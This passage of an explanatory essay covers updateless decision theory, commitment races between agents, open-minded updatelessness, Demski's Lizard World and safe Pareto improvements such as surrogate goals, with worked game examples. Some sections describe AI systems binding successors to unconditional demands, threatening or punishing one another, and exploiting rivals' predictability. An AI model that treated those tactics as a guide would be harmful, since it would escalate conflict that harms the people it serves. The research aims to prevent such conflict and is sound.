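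An agent's prior can determine when it stops learning. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to play Chicken, and each can either commit now to driving straight or keep learning about the other. If only one commits, the other finds out and swerves. If neither does, they eventually agree to toss a coin for who swerves, for an average payoff of −0.5 each. Let *r* be the probability a driver assigns to the other committing now. Committing is worth −10*r*, and continuing to learn is worth −*r* − 0.5(1 − *r*), so committing is better if *r* is below 1/19, or about 5%.

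| Ann's *r* for Ben | Ben's *r* for Ann | Result | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | both go on learning and toss a coin | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | Ann commits, Ben finds out and swerves | 0 | −1 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | both commit and crash | −10 | −10 |

The drivers who crash have the same *r*, but they do not have a common prior. Ben thinks Ann is very unlikely to commit, although anyone who knew her prior could work out that she will. Players in Chicken need to act differently, so in the middle row their different values of *r* prevent a crash, but only if Ben learns about Ann in time. Suppose he keeps learning, hears something reassuring about drivers in general before he hears about Ann, and lowers his *r* to 0.04. He then commits too, and they crash. Each stopped learning when committing looked best by their own beliefs, before learning the one fact that would have stopped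 them.

Agents who commit to resisting bullies can also end up fighting. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standards of fairness. To add numbers to this example, suppose Ann could get at most 10 from a deal and Ben at most 6. Ben can have all 6 as long as Ann takes no more than 6, and each further unit for Ann reduces his share by 1.5. Nash's rule gives 6 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of their maximum, so Ann gets about 7.1 and Ben about 4.3. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben to Nash's, each will see the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

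One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo answered that the race pushes them to commit when they know least. He wasn't certain the problem was serious. He also recalled resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and said he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

A reader of Soto's argument doubted that updateless agents could race to commit, because such an agent only discovers what its decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides first. Soto answered that agents don't know the result of their own reasoning before they finish it, and may think that committing now makes the other more likely to yield, for example because the other is simulating them. He agreed that an agent who thought the other's choice was independent of its own would have no reason to race. The race therefore depends on agents believing that their choices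 are linked, and the same kind of belief lets updateless agents cooperate without communicating.

### Revising a prior without updating it

An agent that commits early may assign the wrong probabilities, or may not have thought of some possibility at all. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for an updateless agent to change its prior in the second case. In its example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first and predicts her perfectly. He swerves if he foresees that she would drive straight at him, and drives straight if he foresees that she would swerve. Alice therefore plans to drive straight whatever she sees.

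But the other driver might be "crazy", meaning that he drives straight whatever Alice would do. If Alice gives this probability *p*, always driving straight is worth −10*p* to her. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth −1, because a normal driver who predicts this policy would also drive straight. Swerving is the better policy if *p* is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice planned to drive straight without ever having thought of crazy drivers. She sees a car coming straight at her, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, now that she knows such drivers are possible. She then follows whichever policy still open to her is best by that prior. If she thinks she should have given each type of driver a probability of 1/2, driving straight was worth −5 by that prior,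 so she swerves.

An updateful Alice would swerve whenever she saw the other car coming straight at her, but an open-minded Alice might not. If she thinks that *p* should have been 0.05, driving straight is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she drives on. She knows that she will crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved.

Open-mindedness can also be exploited. If a normal predictor knows that seeing him drive straight will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will drive straight, and Alice will lose 1. He would have swerved for a closed-minded agent. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and immune to this manipulation. They define one version of open-mindedness that always takes the best policy and another that keeps the old policy when changing it would leave the agent open to exploitation. They prefer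 the first, because under the second Alice would keep driving straight, with an expected payoff of −5. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if a fixed policy is easier for others to predict, which is the same pressure as in the commitment race.

Open-mindedness could fix some mismatches that evidence cannot. In the pledge game, the sceptic gave Green a probability of 0.05 and would never pay, and seeing Red could not change its policy. Suppose that after seeing Red, it realizes it had overlooked a way Green might have come about, and concludes that its prior for Green should have been 0.3. It will now pay if it is more than about 23% confident that its partner will too.

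Whether two open-minded agents end up with closer priors depends on how they choose their new ones, which Macé and colleagues leave open. One well-known rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the odds between the old possibilities fixed when a new one appears. If Ann starts with odds of two to one that the stranger is cooperative and Ben starts with even odds, then under this rule, thinking of a third possibility will never make them agree about the first two. Critics of the rule argue that discovering a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also suggest that agents should be able to revisit their commitments if they discover better principles for choosing priors, but mostly leave this to future work. Two agents who discovered the same principles could reach a common prior without evidence or bargaining.

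### Lizard World

Abram Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in 2024 on different grounds. He argued that a strictly updateless agent with a broad prior may never learn, meaning that nothing it observes changes what it does. In his first example, Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 a week had the coin landed the other way. An agent that values every dollar equally and pays once has the same reason to pay every week. Demski expected readers to start feeling foolish about paying by around the hundredth week. Wei Dai thought that paying was fine, and another reader saw little difference between this case and a single mugging with a recurring charge. Demski conceded that the example would persuade only people who already shared his intuition.

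He thought a second example was stronger. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of 1/2 to being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward any agent whose policy is to behave as an updateful agent would. The agent is on Earth, and Omega offers it the usual deal, worth $450 to those who pay. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $450, the agent refuses, and it will keep refusing no matter how long it lives on Earth without seeing a lizard. If the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, the agent refuses only if the reward is above $44,550.

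Nesov's readers had already raised a similar difficulty with No-mega, the being that rewards people who refuse Omega. Demski argues that an agent can't just leave such worlds out, because it needs a broad prior to learn about a world that might surprise it, and a broad prior will contain some strange worlds. One reader replied that lizards who reward a policy might be offset by others who punish it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel out.

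Imaginary worlds can also permanently prevent two agents from coordinating. Suppose Ann's prior gives a 1% chance to Lizard World, where lizards pay 500 to agents whose policy on Earth is to hunt hare. Hunting stag with Ben would gain her at most 1 more than hunting hare, or 0.99 after allowing for the chance of Lizard World, while the lizards' reward has an expected value of 5. She therefore hunts hare even if she is certain that Ben will hunt stag. Ben's prior gives Lizard World no probability, and he expects her to join him. This can happen even if they have spent twenty years together on Earth and agree about everything that has happened there.

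Demski described what is missing with a condition he called Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and P*ₙ* its beliefs after updating on everything observed up to day *n*. On day *t* the agent chooses the best policy by P*ₖ*, where *k* may lag far behind *t* but must grow without limit. If *k* is always 0, the agent is strictly updateless and violates the condition. If *k* always equals *t*, it is updateful. An agent that sets *k* to half of *t*, rounded down, can still pay Omega for a while. If it sees the coin fall on day 10, it pays until day 19 and stops on day 20, when P*ₖ* first includes the toss. Lizard World stops affecting its choices in the same way.

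The condition conflicts with strict updatelessness, because by P₀ the agent should keep paying forever. Demski used it to show how much people assume when they apply updateless decision theory to a puzzle, since they take for granted that the agent has somehow learned which puzzle it faces. He did not claim that every rational agent must satisfy the condition. He considered two responses. An agent could gradually ignore old links between branches, but then it would sometimes wish it had bound itself earlier. Or it could start with a prior that contains no endless links, but then it would need a reason to think the world contains none.

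Demski also explored a compromise based on bargaining. Suppose Omega will come five times, and the agent has $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million and paying once gives 4.2 million, so the agent should pay twice and then stop. Soto doubted that this escaped the trade-off. On each visit the agent either acts on what it has learned or does not, and he thought no general rule could tell it when doing so was safe.

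Eventual Learning would make Ann and Ben forget the lizards, but they might do so at different speeds. Suppose both start with priors and confidence that favour paying, both see Red on day 10, and they face the pledge game with the same colour every day afterwards. On day n, Ann uses the beliefs she had on day n/2, so she stops paying on day 20. Ben uses the beliefs he had on day n/10, so he would go on until day 100. If he doesn't adjust for her pace, he pays alone for 80 days. After that both refuse, though by their original priors both would have done better to keep paying.

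### Could priors have a right answer?

Dai questioned Demski's starting point by noting that an ordinary Bayesian can also be trapped by a strange prior, such as one in which a god who never intervenes rewards people after death for not eating apples. A reasonable prior would give such gods very little weight, and he asked why it would not do the same for the lizards. He also declined to say that priors are merely subjective. He thought it was part of philosophy to work out what priors are and what they should contain, and that they might turn out to be partly or wholly a matter of what one ought to believe.

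Whether a prior can be correct matters for coordination. If some priors are correct, two agents could reach the same one by reflecting separately, and a mismatch would show that at least one of them had made a mistake or not finished reflecting. Timing would still matter, since an agent that commits early might do so before reaching the correct prior. If priors instead measure how much an agent cares about different worlds, reflection might leave the two agents' priors as different as before.

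Demski replied to Dai that lizards are harder for an updateless agent to get rid of than the god is for an updateful one. But he agreed that people treat some priors as better than others, since when they call Omega's coin fair they mean more than that they personally give it even odds. He compared an agent to an AI system that has to learn which of two priors its makers hold, when acting on an even mixture of the two would be a disaster judged by the true one. The system should update on which prior is right, and Demski thought that people are in a similar position with their own priors. A reader objected that an ordinary updateless system could simply adopt the policy of finding out which prior is right and acting on the answer. That works unless, under one candidate prior, it also matters what the system does in worlds where the other is right, as with the nosy neighbours in Demski's example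 of puppies and rainbows.

### Yudkowsky and Soto on convergence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He argued that updatelessness keeps information from harming an agent, because the agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. On this view, a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent is perverse enough to harm itself in order to punish the first for knowing something. Soto accepted this account and said that his argument had never relied on fear, only on the need to decide in advance how far to act on what one learns.

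They partly answer different questions. An updateless agent can always ignore a piece of information, so by its own prior, being able to use it can't make its best policy worse, as long as nobody else reacts to that ability. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about a single agent and its possible selves, but it doesn't show that two agents' policies will be compatible, because each policy is best by a different prior.

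On that question, Soto is less confident in very capable agents than he says Yudkowsky is. He says he has found no convincing argument that their beliefs or notions of fairness will converge. He grants that such agents may notice that most learning about others is safe before they commit to anything rash. But he judged, without using a model, that the odds were less than even that most of them would reliably coordinate in this way, even when they can interact directly. Kokotajlo is also less sure than Yudkowsky that the commitment race has a good solution, even in theory.

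Competition might favour one kind of agent over time. Soto compares going updateless early to staking everything on the prior, which does extremely well in a few worlds and badly in the rest, so agents that keep updating might survive longer. But they could lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. He does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

### Programs that check each other

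Agents whose beliefs never converge may still be able to make their commitments depend on each other. The simplest case is a program that can read its partner's program. Suppose Ann writes one that hunts the stag if Ben's program is identical to hers and hunts the hare otherwise. She never hunts the stag alone, so she gets 4 if Ben submits the same program and 3 if he doesn't. She no longer needs to be 75% confident that he will hunt the stag, so it doesn't matter if their priors differ on how likely that is.

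The difficulty is now writing the same program. If Ben's program has the same purpose but different wording, both will hunt hare. A less rigid program would look for a joint policy that both support and play its part once it was confident that the other would too. One of Soto's readers proposed this for Chicken, with a fallback for partners who have a different joint policy in mind. The fallback gives them slightly less than they would have got under the policy the program considers best, so that they have a reason to move towards that policy. The reader acknowledged that the programs will reach agreement only if their notions of what is best are compatible. Soto added that finding a joint policy involves thinking hard about the other side, which an agent in a commitment race may judge too risky.

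Conditional commitments can also fail because of timing. In an April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and discover each other's commitments too late. Each could have promised to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's. But each might fear that the other would learn of this promise and demand more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment. Another proposal would give every commitment a waiting period, after which agents could make it binding or withdraw it depending on what others had done. Its author conceded that the waiting period would create new races.

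### Making a mismatch cheaper

Agents could make incompatible demands less harmful instead of trying to prevent them. One way is through safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises that the agents do not have to agree on a fair division first. For instance, they could bargain as before but, if bargaining fails, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

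Another example is a surrogate goal, which we can apply to the threat game. In that game, the threatener expected 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 from threatening, and the target, which planned to refuse, expected to lose 10.

Suppose the target adopts a new goal, say that nobody should burn a particular flag, and becomes as likely to give in to a threat against the flag as to the original threat. The threatener loses 49 if it burns the flag, instead of the 50 it would lose by carrying out the original threat. It then expects 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 49 = 6.3, so it threatens the flag. The target still refuses. If the threatener burns the flag, the target loses nothing that it originally cared about. Both expect to do better by their own priors, without having tried to settle their disagreement about whether the target will give in.

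A threatener will threaten to burn the flag only if it thinks the target is at least 62% likely to give in, compared with 62.5% for the original threat. A few threateners will therefore make threats they would not have made before. This effect is small only because burning the flag is nearly as bad for the threatener as carrying out the original threat.

Whether each agent would agree to such a change depends on its beliefs. The target might fear that a threatener will demand more once failed bargaining does less harm. The center relies on results by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), who proved that agents will individually prefer a certain safe Pareto improvement under several assumptions. One assumption concerns what each agent believes about partners who refuse to take part. Ann offers a milder outcome only to partners who don't bargain harder against agents like her. She has to believe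 that Ben won't bargain harder, because he would then lose the offer. If her prior leads her to expect that Ben will ignore this condition and demand more from anyone who uses these schemes, she may decline.

Each agent must also be able to verify what its partner would have done if the agent had not taken part. The center has not settled whether this means what the partner does when the agent declines, or what the partner would have done if it had known from the start that the agent would decline. These can differ, since a partner might demand 60% whether or not the agent takes part, but have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the agent wouldn't. Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to choose between them, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can solve this problem under the same assumptions.

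The center thinks a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that rushes to commit could lose the option of using one. The center's agenda includes studying how early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might accidentally lose that option.

### Planning when beliefs are inconsistent

Engineers face a related problem with robots that can't share everything they see. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) describes a method for two robots that share a task but have made different observations. Each robot lists what the other might have seen. For each possibility, it works out which joint action would be best if both had all the data, and it picks the joint action that is most likely to be best. It then simulates the other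 robot's reasoning to find the probability that the other will pick the same one. If that probability is too low, it communicates.

Shimron and Indelman tested the method in simulation, with two robots looking for fires on a grid of four squares. Each robot had privately seen that the square to the right was probably empty, using a sensor that is correct 75% of the time. One observation left that square more uncertain than the one below, so a robot that used only its own data would go right. The two observations together left the square below more uncertain than the one to the right. With the new method, both robots went down without exchanging data, as they would have if they had shared everything. Over 25 runs they averaged −1.31 on a measure of remaining uncertainty, where higher is better. The older methods averaged −1.37, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

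The robots can imitate each other because they have the same prior and the same goal, and each knows this. Without a common prior, the check can give a false guarantee. Suppose Ann and Ben use the method to decide about the stranger after one favourable sign that both have seen. Neither has private observations, so Ann concludes that Ben's probability is 4/5, like hers, and that he is certain to hunt the stag. But his probability is 2/3, and he takes the hare. If she knew his prior, she could predict this, but the method resolves a predicted mismatch by exchanging observations, and they have none left to exchange.
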